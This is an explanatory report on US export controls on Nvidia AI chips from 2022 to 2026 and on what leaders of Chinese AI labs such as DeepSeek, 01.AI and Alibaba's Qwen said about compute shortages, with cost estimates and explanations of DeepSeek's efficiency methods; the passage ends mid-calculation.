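# Chinese AI Lab Leaders on US Chip Export Controls and Limited Compute

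## What the US chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence to sell advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time its stated policy was to refuse one. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that do many calculations in parallel, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Chinese AI labs use them to build and run their models. Since 2024 the heads of several labs have described a shortage of compute, or available computing capacity, in interviews, at public events and to investors. Their statements do not make clear whether they lack chips, money or both, or how much of the shortage the export controls cause.

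The speakers come from six organisations with very different financial resources. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up the DeepSeek lab in 2023. 01.AI is the start-up of Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China. Zhipu is a Beijing start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, and Moonshot, also in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. The Qwen team builds models for Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, develops its own models and sells cloud computing. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for chips with profits from their large businesses, unlike start-ups that rely on investors' money.

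### What a lab does with its chips

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both need the same chips, and so do the experiments researchers run to find out what is worth training. Outsiders tend to overlook these experiments.

DeepSeek put the training of its December 2024 model, V3, at 2,788,000 GPU-hours, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A lab with 10,000 of the same chips could finish that run in under twelve days. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert objected that the final run is a poor guide to a model's real cost, and CSIS agrees. Trial runs, abandoned ideas and users' requests also take up chips, so a lab whose product suddenly becomes popular may have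 fewer left for research.

The effect of having fewer chips depends on the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably as compute, data and model size grow. Each further improvement of the same size requires multiplying compute, rather than adding a fixed amount. CSIS cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that the compute available to AI was growing 4.6-fold a year, while better methods tripled what each unit of compute could achieve each year. Over two years, a lab that kept up with the methods but added no chips would increase its effective compute 9-fold. A lab that also added chips at the general rate would increase it about 190-fold. CSIS calls its own extrapolation from these estimates highly oversimplified, and the exact ratio is unreliable.

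The direction still seems right, and it explains why clever engineering alone does not remove the disadvantage. Labs with plenty of chips adopt the same techniques and use the compute they save to train larger models. A lab with fewer chips can still reach a given level of performance, but later, when its competitors already have better models.

### The rules from 2022 to 2024

Only a few chips come up again and again in what the lab leaders say.

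| Nvidia chip | What it is | Lawful to sell to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Leading AI chip until 2022 | Until October 2022 |
| H100 | Its successor, of the Hopper generation | Never |
| A800, H800 | Versions of the A100 and H100 made for China | Late 2022 to October 2023 |
| H20 | A weaker Hopper chip made for China | Until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | A stronger Hopper chip | By licence, from January 2026 |
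| B300 | Of the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper | Never |
| RTX PRO 5500 | A card for professional workstations | Yes, with deliveries due from early 2027 |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the first rules on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules added advanced chips to the list of goods that need an export licence. They also covered equipment China could use to make its own. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories producing logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or finer faced a "presumption of denial", meaning they would normally be refused.

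The chip rule left a gap, CSIS explains, because it restricted a chip only if both its processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, exceeded a threshold. US officials knew that the rule would block the A100 and the H100, and expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100 from 2017. They assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip for China. But Nvidia builds fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts, and it made the A800 by blowing some of the A100's fuses, which slowed the interconnect without reducing processing power. The H800, the counterpart of the H100, took only minor re-engineering. For about a year, Chinese labs could therefore lawfully buy chips close to the best in the world. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, including chips with little use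 in AI.

Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded on 17 October 2023 with new rules, announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rules dropped the interconnect test, so a chip could be restricted for its processing power alone, and added a second threshold for processing power relative to chip size. These changes ended sales of the A800 and H800. The rules also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, which stopped them from using foreign subsidiaries to avoid the controls. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2024), the bureau put its rules into force before public comment was complete, partly to prevent stockpiling. But the year's delay had already given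 Chinese buyers time to buy the chips. CSIS (2025) points out that DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 model, on H800s.

After October 2023, Chinese labs could still buy the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within the new limits, and consumer graphics cards, which the rule exempted. They could also rent computing power. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists computing bought from third parties among the things that remained available to Chinese firms, and much of it was available until a rule of 19 November 2026 on overseas data centres.

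The 2024 rules mainly targeted China's ability to make substitutes for restricted chips and changed little about which chips it could buy. In December, the US government restricted sales to all of China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it running. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* places this step within a longer effort to keep China from obtaining or producing alternatives. The government also restricted more chipmaking equipment and software tools that year. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes this as a shift in focus from who may obtain a technology to what limits a country's capability.

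### The H20 and the H200 in 2025 and 2026

Policy then changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20, leaving Chinese labs with only weaker cards to buy, and three months later it assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra.

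The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half the number shipped to users in the United States. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips first, and the buyer must screen remote users. A separate proclamation put a 25% duty on certain advanced chips entering the United States, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The duty applies to the H200 because it is made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing. A Chinese company that wanted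 H200s for its own data centre abroad, in Malaysia for example, still faced a presumption of denial.

Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, but on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in August, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and had no plans to ship more, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips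 to China* (2026).

By October 2026, Chinese labs could not lawfully buy the B300 and needed approval from both the US and Chinese governments to buy the H200. They could order the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card, without a licence, and the rules led companies that wanted data-centre chips to order it instead. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, says the three companies ordered more than three million of these cards at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceeded six million, while planned world output for 2027 was at most three million. One source said Nvidia had warned partners to expect 5 to 10% of what they asked for. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that buyers want the card mainly for inference and that Nvidia will probably give much of its manufacturing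 capacity to its next generation of data-centre chips.

### Four causes of scarcity

When lab leaders say they lack compute, they often don't distinguish between US licensing, Beijing's discouragement of Nvidia purchases, Huawei's limited production and a lack of money. One way to separate these causes is to ask what would have to change for the labs to get the chips.

Access to Blackwell chips inside China depends on a decision in Washington. Labs clearly want them. Alvin Wang Graylin spoke to practitioners at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and found that frontier training still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware that labs accessed through partners abroad (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*).

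The H200, by contrast, had US approval. About 600,000 of the chips sat in Hong Kong in early November 2026 while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Most of that stock had probably not been paid for, since $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, about a third of the price of the weaker workstation card. China's economic planning agency decides on each purchase separately, so a lab waiting for these chips needs Chinese approval. The Information reported in July that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, for training only, because officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Beijing says it is worried about dependence on American technology, a concern that four years of export controls have presumably done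 a lot to create.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic substitute, but good ones are in short supply. In Xu (2025), *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, repeated an earlier warning that mainland China would trail in chip manufacturing "for a relatively long time". Huawei compensates by connecting many weaker chips into one machine. By September 2025 it had deployed more than 300 clusters of up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 115,000 chips if every cluster was full. Xu gave no figure for total output. The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei designed for training, was not due until the last quarter of 2026. Practitioners in Shanghai told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind, and one called them "less than H100". The US limits on memory and chipmaking tools also affect this shortage, though outsiders can't say how much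 better Huawei would do without them.

Software makes it harder to replace Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend chips. Labs that have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, must adapt and tune it for Ascend. As a result, a lab can own Ascend chips and still have less usable compute than the specifications suggest. Graylin counts the engineers' time as a separate burden of the chip shortage. Huawei has a counterpart to CUDA called CANN, which Xu promised to open to outside developers by the end of 2025.

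Speakers differ most on how much a lack of money contributes to the compute shortage. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that US private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, but notes that it leaves out Chinese state funds and other public spending. Graylin found that chatbots and other text services earn little inside China, so labs look abroad for revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still placed orders worth $35 billion, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain any shortage at those three companies.

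For a start-up, a shortage of money is harder to distinguish from a shortage of chips, because scarcity raises chip prices. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, one person told Reuters in the AsiaOne report, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. A founder who cannot afford one is short of money, but the servers would cost less if Washington and Beijing let more chips through.

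## What Liang Wenfeng and Kai-Fu Lee said in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024 the Chinese business outlet Waves asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek planned to raise money. The interviewer, Lily Yu, had seen reports that High-Flyer might spin the lab off and list it on the stock market. Liang said he had no short-term financing plans. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, in the English version in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He said the problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

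Liang made the remark about chips to explain why he didn't need investors. According to *Who is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek*, a Reuters profile published in Business Recorder, he had given only one other media interview by January 2025. Much of the later argument about the export controls relies on this one reply.

### High-Flyer's money and chips

Yu had also done the first interview with Liang, in May 2023, when DeepSeek was new. High-Flyer, which trades using computer models, had managed more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu 于, 2023) reports that it spent about 200 million yuan on a first computing cluster with 1,100 GPUs, then 1 billion yuan on a second with about 10,000 A100s. At most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs at the time. Liang said he had bought the GPUs mainly out of curiosity about the limits of AI, and that trading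 alone would have needed only a few. High-Flyer was among the first in the region to get the A100, in 2021, more than a year before the first US rules, so the controls could only affect its later purchases.

On money, Liang had been less confident in 2023. He told Yu that he was talking to outside funders, and that venture capitalists wanted a quick exit and were unlikely to pay for a lab that put research first. "Never" was therefore a little strong. High-Flyer's budget covered what DeepSeek wanted to do, and other investors weren't offering much on terms he liked. (DeepSeek did take outside money in May 2026, more than 50 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.)

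The most concrete support for Liang's account of a chip shortage comes from a paper he co-wrote, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). It describes a network that could connect 16,384 GPUs, but DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The paper does not name the policy, but the end of H800 sales in October 2023 fits. However, ChinaTalk's introduction to the interview repeats a guess by the chip analyst Dylan Patel that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Hopper GPUs. If Patel was right, the lab had far more chips than it admitted to, and it lacked chips for growth rather than a basic supply.

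The same paper also complicates the part of Liang's reply about money. Filling the network would have taken about 14,300 more cards. At roughly $30,000 each, the price of an H100 in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, they would have cost some $430 million, nearly three times what High-Flyer spent on its 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer could perhaps have found the money. But Zhao and colleagues mention clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and others, and call their "exorbitant costs" a significant barrier for smaller organisations, including start-ups such as DeepSeek. Liang's reply seems right for a lab of DeepSeek's size in 2024, but much less certain for one large enough to match the leaders.

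### The other shortage Liang named

Elsewhere in the 2024 interview, Liang described a handicap unrelated to chip shipments. He estimated that China's best labs needed twice as much compute as the best foreign labs to get the same result, because they were behind in model structure and training. He thought they might also need twice as much data, which would double the compute again, to four times as much. He offered no measurements to support these estimates.

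A chip shortage causes neither factor, but it makes both more harmful. A lab that needs four times as much compute for the same result can do about as much with 10,000 GPUs as a leading lab could with 2,500.

Liang blamed the handicap on habit. He said Chinese companies had spent thirty years making money from other people's technology, and that "what we lack in innovation is definitely not capital". In his view, ByteDance and Tencent earned plenty but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to produce something new. He gave a similar explanation for part of the trouble with Chinese-made chips, saying their developers had no technical community around them and got their information second-hand. Chips were thus one of two shortages he named, and he did not blame the US government for all of the trouble with them.

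### How DeepSeek economised

Liang told Waves that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps. Two of its methods matter most here.

The first, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it uses all the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in each of many "attention heads" that work in parallel. In a long conversation, these take up a lot of GPU memory. DeepSeek's model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short vector for each token and stores that instead. In the notation of the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), slightly simplified, this short vector is c = W₁h, where h is the token's vector. The model stores c, plus a small vector that records position, and computes the keys as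 W₂c and the values as W₃c. It learns the three matrices W during training.

According to Yu's article, the design needs 5 to 13% as much memory as the usual one. Zhao and colleagues give figures of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, or about 14% as much. The saving is smaller in this comparison because Llama already uses another memory-saving design. Needing less memory helps mostly in inference, because one GPU can serve more users at once. This helps explain how DeepSeek could charge 1 yuan per million tokens in May 2024, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and still make a small profit, by Liang's account.

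The second method, mixture of experts, reduces computation. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and divides most of them into groups called experts. In each layer that uses experts, the model scores 256 of them for each token and runs the eight with the highest scores, plus one that always runs. It therefore uses only 37 billion parameters per token. Training takes about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needs, because Llama uses all its parameters for every token.

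The method places experts on different GPUs, so data must keep moving between chips. The export controls slowed this movement, because the H800 exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted version. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The data then crosses the slower network between servers up to four times instead of eight, and the chips pass it on inside each server. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones. In tests on smaller models, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

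Almost all of V3's $5.576 million training cost was for pre-training, in which a model learns from raw text. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final stage took 5,000. On 2,048 H800s, the total comes to 1,361 hours, or about 57 days.

DeepSeek's training cost estimate assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour and, as the company acknowledged, leaves out research and trial runs. Buying 2,048 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost about $61 million, eleven times the estimate, excluding engineers' salaries.

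Within those limits, the figure is credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to V3 and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The agreement also means that V3 followed the scaling laws.

### Lee's stockpile and the $3 million model

Kai-Fu Lee talked about saving chips before he talked about export controls. In March 2024 he told a business audience in Hong Kong that 01.AI was "very, very diligent to save GPU" costs, because investors would soon demand profits and start-ups that behaved like a "science fair" would run out of money. Hetzner (2024), in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*, does not report him mentioning the US rules.

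The controls came up two months later, in a Bloomberg interview for the launch of the Yi-Large model. *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024) reports that 01.AI had stockpiled Nvidia chips when a US ban looked likely. Alibaba, an investor in the company, supplied more H100s, and the rest were H800s. "Necessity is the mother of invention," Lee said.

How 01.AI or Alibaba obtained H100s is unclear. Lee said the chips had entered China legally, but the rules of October 2022 covered the H100 from the start, and he founded 01.AI only in March 2023. The company could have stockpiled H800s during its first seven months, when they were still on sale. In January 2025, when rumours spread that 01.AI had sold its GPUs, Lee said that it owned none and trained its models on cloud services, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. Perhaps a cloud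 company held the stockpile for it. Either way, 01.AI's access to chips depended heavily on Alibaba.

In November 2024 Lee said that 01.AI had trained its latest model, Yi-Lightning, for $3 million on 2,000 GPUs, while GPT-4 had cost OpenAI $80 to $100 million. He said Chinese companies had to be thrifty because US regulations limited their access to GPUs and because they had lower valuations than American AI companies.

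At $2 per GPU-hour, $3 million buys 1.5 million GPU-hours, a little over half of what V3 needed. A cluster of 2,000 GPUs would use those hours in about 31 days, so the $3 million figure is possible. It is hard to check further because the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) doesn't give the training hours, number of GPUs or model size.

Tom's Hardware objected that the numbers "do not add up", since 2,000 H100s would cost $6 million to buy. The correct figure is $60 million, and in any case the purchase price is a poor guide to the cost of using the chips for a month. A better reason for doubt is the comparison with GPT-4, which came out nineteen months earlier. If methods were improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimated, the same result would have cost $14 to $18 million by October 2024 without any special thrift. Lee's figure is several times lower than that, but nowhere near thirty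 times lower. It also presumably covers only the final training run, as DeepSeek's does.

Whether Yi-Lightning equaled GPT-4 depends on the test. It came sixth on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers, just ahead of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it scored 83.5 to GPT-4o's 90.5. 01.AI acknowledged the discrepancy between votes and benchmarks and attributed it to its focus on what users like.

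Lee also had a commercial reason to publicize the model's $3 million cost. In May he had told Bloomberg that 01.AI would start looking for new investors by the end of the year, and the low cost would help attract them.

### Why 01.AI stopped training its largest models

In the first week of January 2025, a rumour spread that 01.AI had sold its training team to Alibaba. Lee denied a sale, but most of the people who trained 01.AI's models and ran its computing systems did move to Alibaba, in connection with a joint laboratory the two companies announced on 2 January. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cited sources who said the companies had agreed a price for about 60 staff. Lee would not disclose the terms.

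01.AI did give up its largest models, but it made that decision well before 2025. In an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, reprinted by Wallstreetcn as *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025), Lee said the company had dropped its planned Yi-X-Large between May and June 2024. In roughly the same weeks, he was telling Bloomberg about stockpiled H100s. 01.AI kept a small team and planned to continue training models, but none larger than Yi-Lightning.

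Lee's reasons were that Yi-Large had turned out neither fast nor cheap, that each further increase in compute was bringing less improvement for the money, and that only large companies could afford to continue. He also mentioned chips, again together with money, saying that Chinese companies "face chip limitations" and raise far less than similar American ones, at far lower valuations.

Lee's own figures suggest that money alone was enough to decide the matter. He put the cost of running 5,000 to 10,000 GPUs at $200 to $300 million a year. 01.AI's 2024 revenue was a little over 100 million yuan, about $14 million, and the funding round it was completing in May 2024 totaled $250 million. Running such a cluster for one year would have used up most or all of that round and cost 14 to 21 times the company's revenue.

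Even without export controls, 01.AI might not have been able to afford many more chips. Lee's estimate implies a price of about $3.40 to $4.60 per GPU-hour, around twice the rate DeepSeek assumed. Some of the difference may be due to scarcity, and some to other costs that Lee included. But even at $2 an hour, 10,000 GPUs would cost $175 million a year, more than twelve times 01.AI's revenue. The controls could still have mattered indirectly, if investors valued Chinese labs less because they expected them to run short of chips. Lee listed chip shortages and low valuations as problems but did not connect them.

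By March 2025, Kai-Fu Lee expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to last as Chinese developers of large models, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025). All three could draw on profits from another business. The US export controls applied to them as much as to 01.AI.

### The dispute of January 2025

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. Within days, Americans were arguing about what its success meant for the export controls. Liang did not join the debate. He spoke at a closed-door symposium with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' request for an interview.

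One side thought that the controls had failed or even backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that they may be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. DeepSeek's V3, which was designed around the H800's slow connections, lends support to this view. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3 (30.84 million) on better chips and performed no better. Liang had said in 2024 that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability from "limited resources". If his engineers learned to do this because chips were scarce, they will still know how when they have more.

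Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered in an essay the same week. He was not a neutral party, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had already called for stricter controls, but his argument can be judged on its merits. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* reports that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models seven to ten months older, at a lower cost. Amodei thought the savings were in line with the usual fall in costs over time. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* also gives his figure for training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models at the time, as a few tens of millions of dollars. The popular contrast between $5 million and hundreds of millions was therefore misleading. Gregory Allen of CSIS also told a congressional committee that the comparison was unfair.

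The claim that scarcity produced the methods is also only partly right. Limiting each token to four servers was clearly a response to the H800, but according to Liang, multi-head latent attention came from a young researcher who reviewed how attention designs had developed and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months getting it to work.

The other side could quote Liang. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* contrasts his remark about chip bans with V3's results. The remark has merits as evidence, since he made it six months before the dispute, to Chinese readers, in answer to a question about something else. He had money, so he wasn't blaming the controls for a failure to raise it. He also criticised Chinese companies freely in the same interview, and his later paper described a network that could support eight times as many GPUs as DeepSeek installed.

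Still, the remark shows that Liang wanted more chips than he could get, not how much the shortage set DeepSeek back. A delay of seven to ten months could have other causes, including the fourfold handicap in methods that Liang himself described. By Epoch AI's estimates, more chips and better methods were together raising the leading labs' effective compute about fourteenfold a year. At that pace, a fourfold handicap amounts to a lag of roughly six months, which would account for most of the delay even without export controls. DeepSeek had probably closed part of the gap in methods by the time it trained V3, in which case chips explain more of the delay, but nobody has measured how much.

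The rules had also had little time to work. GPUs last for years, and DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had, so the stricter rules of October 2023 would begin to constrain it only when it wanted to train a model too large for those chips. CSIS thought that controls could at best slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, and only if the United States prevented large-scale smuggling and Huawei failed to provide a real alternative to Nvidia.

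## What lab leaders said about the compute gap from January to October 2026

On 10 January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual work people do.) DeepSeek sent nobody. Six months later, a leaked transcript showed DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng discussing many of the same topics with investors in more detail.

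### The AGI-Next summit

Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that US compute might be 10 to 100 times greater than "ours". He thought it also mattered how labs used their compute. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount into next-generation research, while at Qwen "just fulfilling delivery requirements" used up most of the compute (ChinaTalk, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

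If Lin is right about delivery, the gap in research compute is larger than the gap in chips. Suppose, for illustration, that an American lab has ten times the total compute of a Chinese lab, and that the American lab spends half its compute on research while the Chinese lab spends a tenth. The American lab would then have fifty times as much compute for research.

Alibaba can pay for chips, and it chooses how to divide the ones it has. Lin said much of Qwen's work was tied to Alibaba Cloud's customers, so some of his team's compute shortage reflects Alibaba's decision to serve them first.

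The moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin said 20%, and called that optimistic because of the American head start, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

Lin did see one advantage in being poor, which is that it forces labs to tune their algorithms and computing systems to each other. Rich labs have little reason to do this because they can waste GPUs on models that turn out to be useless. He wondered whether a Chinese company might go further and design its next model and its next chip together.

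Lin's own experience suggests how hard that would be. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him what models would look like in three years, since a new chip takes about that long. He wouldn't commit himself, and said he didn't know whether he would still be at the company. Models kept the same basic design, the Transformer, and he now regrets not pushing harder. Even with a correct forecast, Alibaba would still have needed a factory able to make the chip.

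Chinese labs have found real savings, but they are small compared with the gap Lin described. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, told the summit that a different training algorithm, Muon, had doubled what its models learned from each token. If the compute gap is ten to a hundred times, a doubling would still leave a gap of five to fifty times. Yang also reported a larger gain, a six- to tenfold speed-up from a new attention design, but it applies to long tasks and not to all of a lab's work.

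Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was much more hopeful than Lin and thought it highly likely that a Chinese company would lead in AI. He named lithography, the step in chipmaking that prints circuits onto silicon, as the hardware obstacle. That obstacle limits what China can manufacture, so US restrictions on chipmaking tools matter more to it than restrictions on Nvidia's sales. He also mentioned the software for Chinese chips and Chinese businesses' reluctance to pay for AI, but he thought the lack of people willing to take very risky bets was more important than any of these. In his view, Chinese teams could do better than others with few GPUs once somebody had proved an idea, but they avoided problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knew whether a solution existed.

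Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned against taking comfort from China's success with open models, which anyone can download. "Our gap might still be widening," he said, because most American models are closed and outsiders can't see how good the best ones are. He did not blame chips for this. Zhipu had just listed its shares in Hong Kong, and Tang questioned whether the improvement from spending another $1 billion or $2 billion on scale was worth the money. He wanted labs to judge themselves by how much intelligence they gained per unit of resources, a standard that suits a company with limited resources but may also be the right one.

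### The leaked minutes

Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the minutes, which began to circulate on 22 July. They are supposed to record an online meeting with investors on 20 May, during DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The best evidence for them is *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily. The newspaper obtained the text and checked it with institutions that had invested in DeepSeek, and they vouched for it. DeepSeek did not answer the newspaper's questions.

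The wording is less reliable than the general content, because the text appears to come from speech-recognition software. In one passage, Liang talks about training a model as large as "AI", where a company's name is presumably missing. In another, an investor asks about a coding agent at the "MILES/office" level. The Lowdown (2026), a newsletter that translated part of the session, interprets MILES as DeepSeek's own training software, but "Mythos/Opus", the names of two Anthropic models, would make more sense.

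The minutes give several figures for how far Liang thinks China trails the US. In 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of quotations, he says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, and finally, "simply put", two years. Yicai Global reported 12 to 18 months, while Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported six to 18. Liang may have been thinking aloud, or the software may have garbled his words.

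He is more definite about the cause, attributing every difference people see between China and the United States, whether in talent, models or applications, to computing resources. He says DeepSeek had done its work with about a twentieth of American compute and wanted to cut the delay to six months or even three.

A twentieth falls within the range Lin gave in January, although neither man explained how he had measured the gap. In May DeepSeek had a mixed stock of chips with the computing power of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs. Most of the chips had arrived in the previous month or two, so DeepSeek must have trained its earlier models on considerably fewer.

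Liang's claim that compute explains everything is hard to reconcile with other things he says in the same meeting. Asked about the high-quality data that experts label by hand for the later stages of training, he says the limit is time, not money or GPUs, because OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier and Chinese labs had been working on it seriously for only half a year. A few questions earlier, though, he had said that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much labelling as the American labs, so it is unclear how much money matters here. About half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and more GPUs would not free them from that work.

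He also complains that too many Chinese companies are building the same kind of model, while in the United States perhaps three are, and resources are concentrated in those few. If China's chips went to only three or four labs, each would have more, even with no change in US rules.

Liang's claim about talent differs from his 2024 estimate that weaker methods forced Chinese labs to use up to four times as much compute for the same result. In the minutes, he says there is almost no gap in people and that any gap comes from the lack of compute. Both statements could be true if DeepSeek's methods had caught up by 2026. A lack of compute could plausibly cause a talent gap, because researchers learn from experiments and experiments need chips. Yao, who had worked in both countries, nevertheless considered the willingness to take risks more important than hardware. Liang was also speaking to investors,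 who would rather hear about a shortage that their money might fix.

DeepSeek's shortage also differed from Qwen's, where serving customers used most of Lin's chips. Liang says that revenue from business customers ultimately depends on demand rather than compute, and that DeepSeek prices its service to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months. Chips for inference would soon pay for themselves if there were enough customers. Liang instead lacks compute for training larger models. DeepSeek chose the size of its models to fit the resources it had and was nowhere near the point where further scaling stops helping.

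### Whether DeepSeek could afford the largest models

In 2024 Liang said that money had never been the problem. In the minutes he says that DeepSeek could spend all 50 billion yuan from the funding round and still be unable to train a model as large as the world's largest. Even if it trained one, he says, it couldn't afford to run it.

He estimates that the largest models use about 800 billion parameters for each token (their active parameters), while the largest Chinese models use tens of billions. Training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, which combine Blackwell chips with an Nvidia processor, or 200,000 Huawei 950s. Research would require more chips. A GB300 is much faster than a Hopper chip, but even if they were equally fast, 50,000 would be two and a half times DeepSeek's whole stock.

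DeepSeek's own V3 provides a rough check. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 800 billion active parameters has about 22 times as many as V3, so training it on the same text would take 22 times V3's GPU-hours. That is some 60 million GPU-hours, or about four months on 20,000 H-equivalents. But labs normally train larger models on more text. If the text also grew 22-fold, training would take more than seven years on the same chips.

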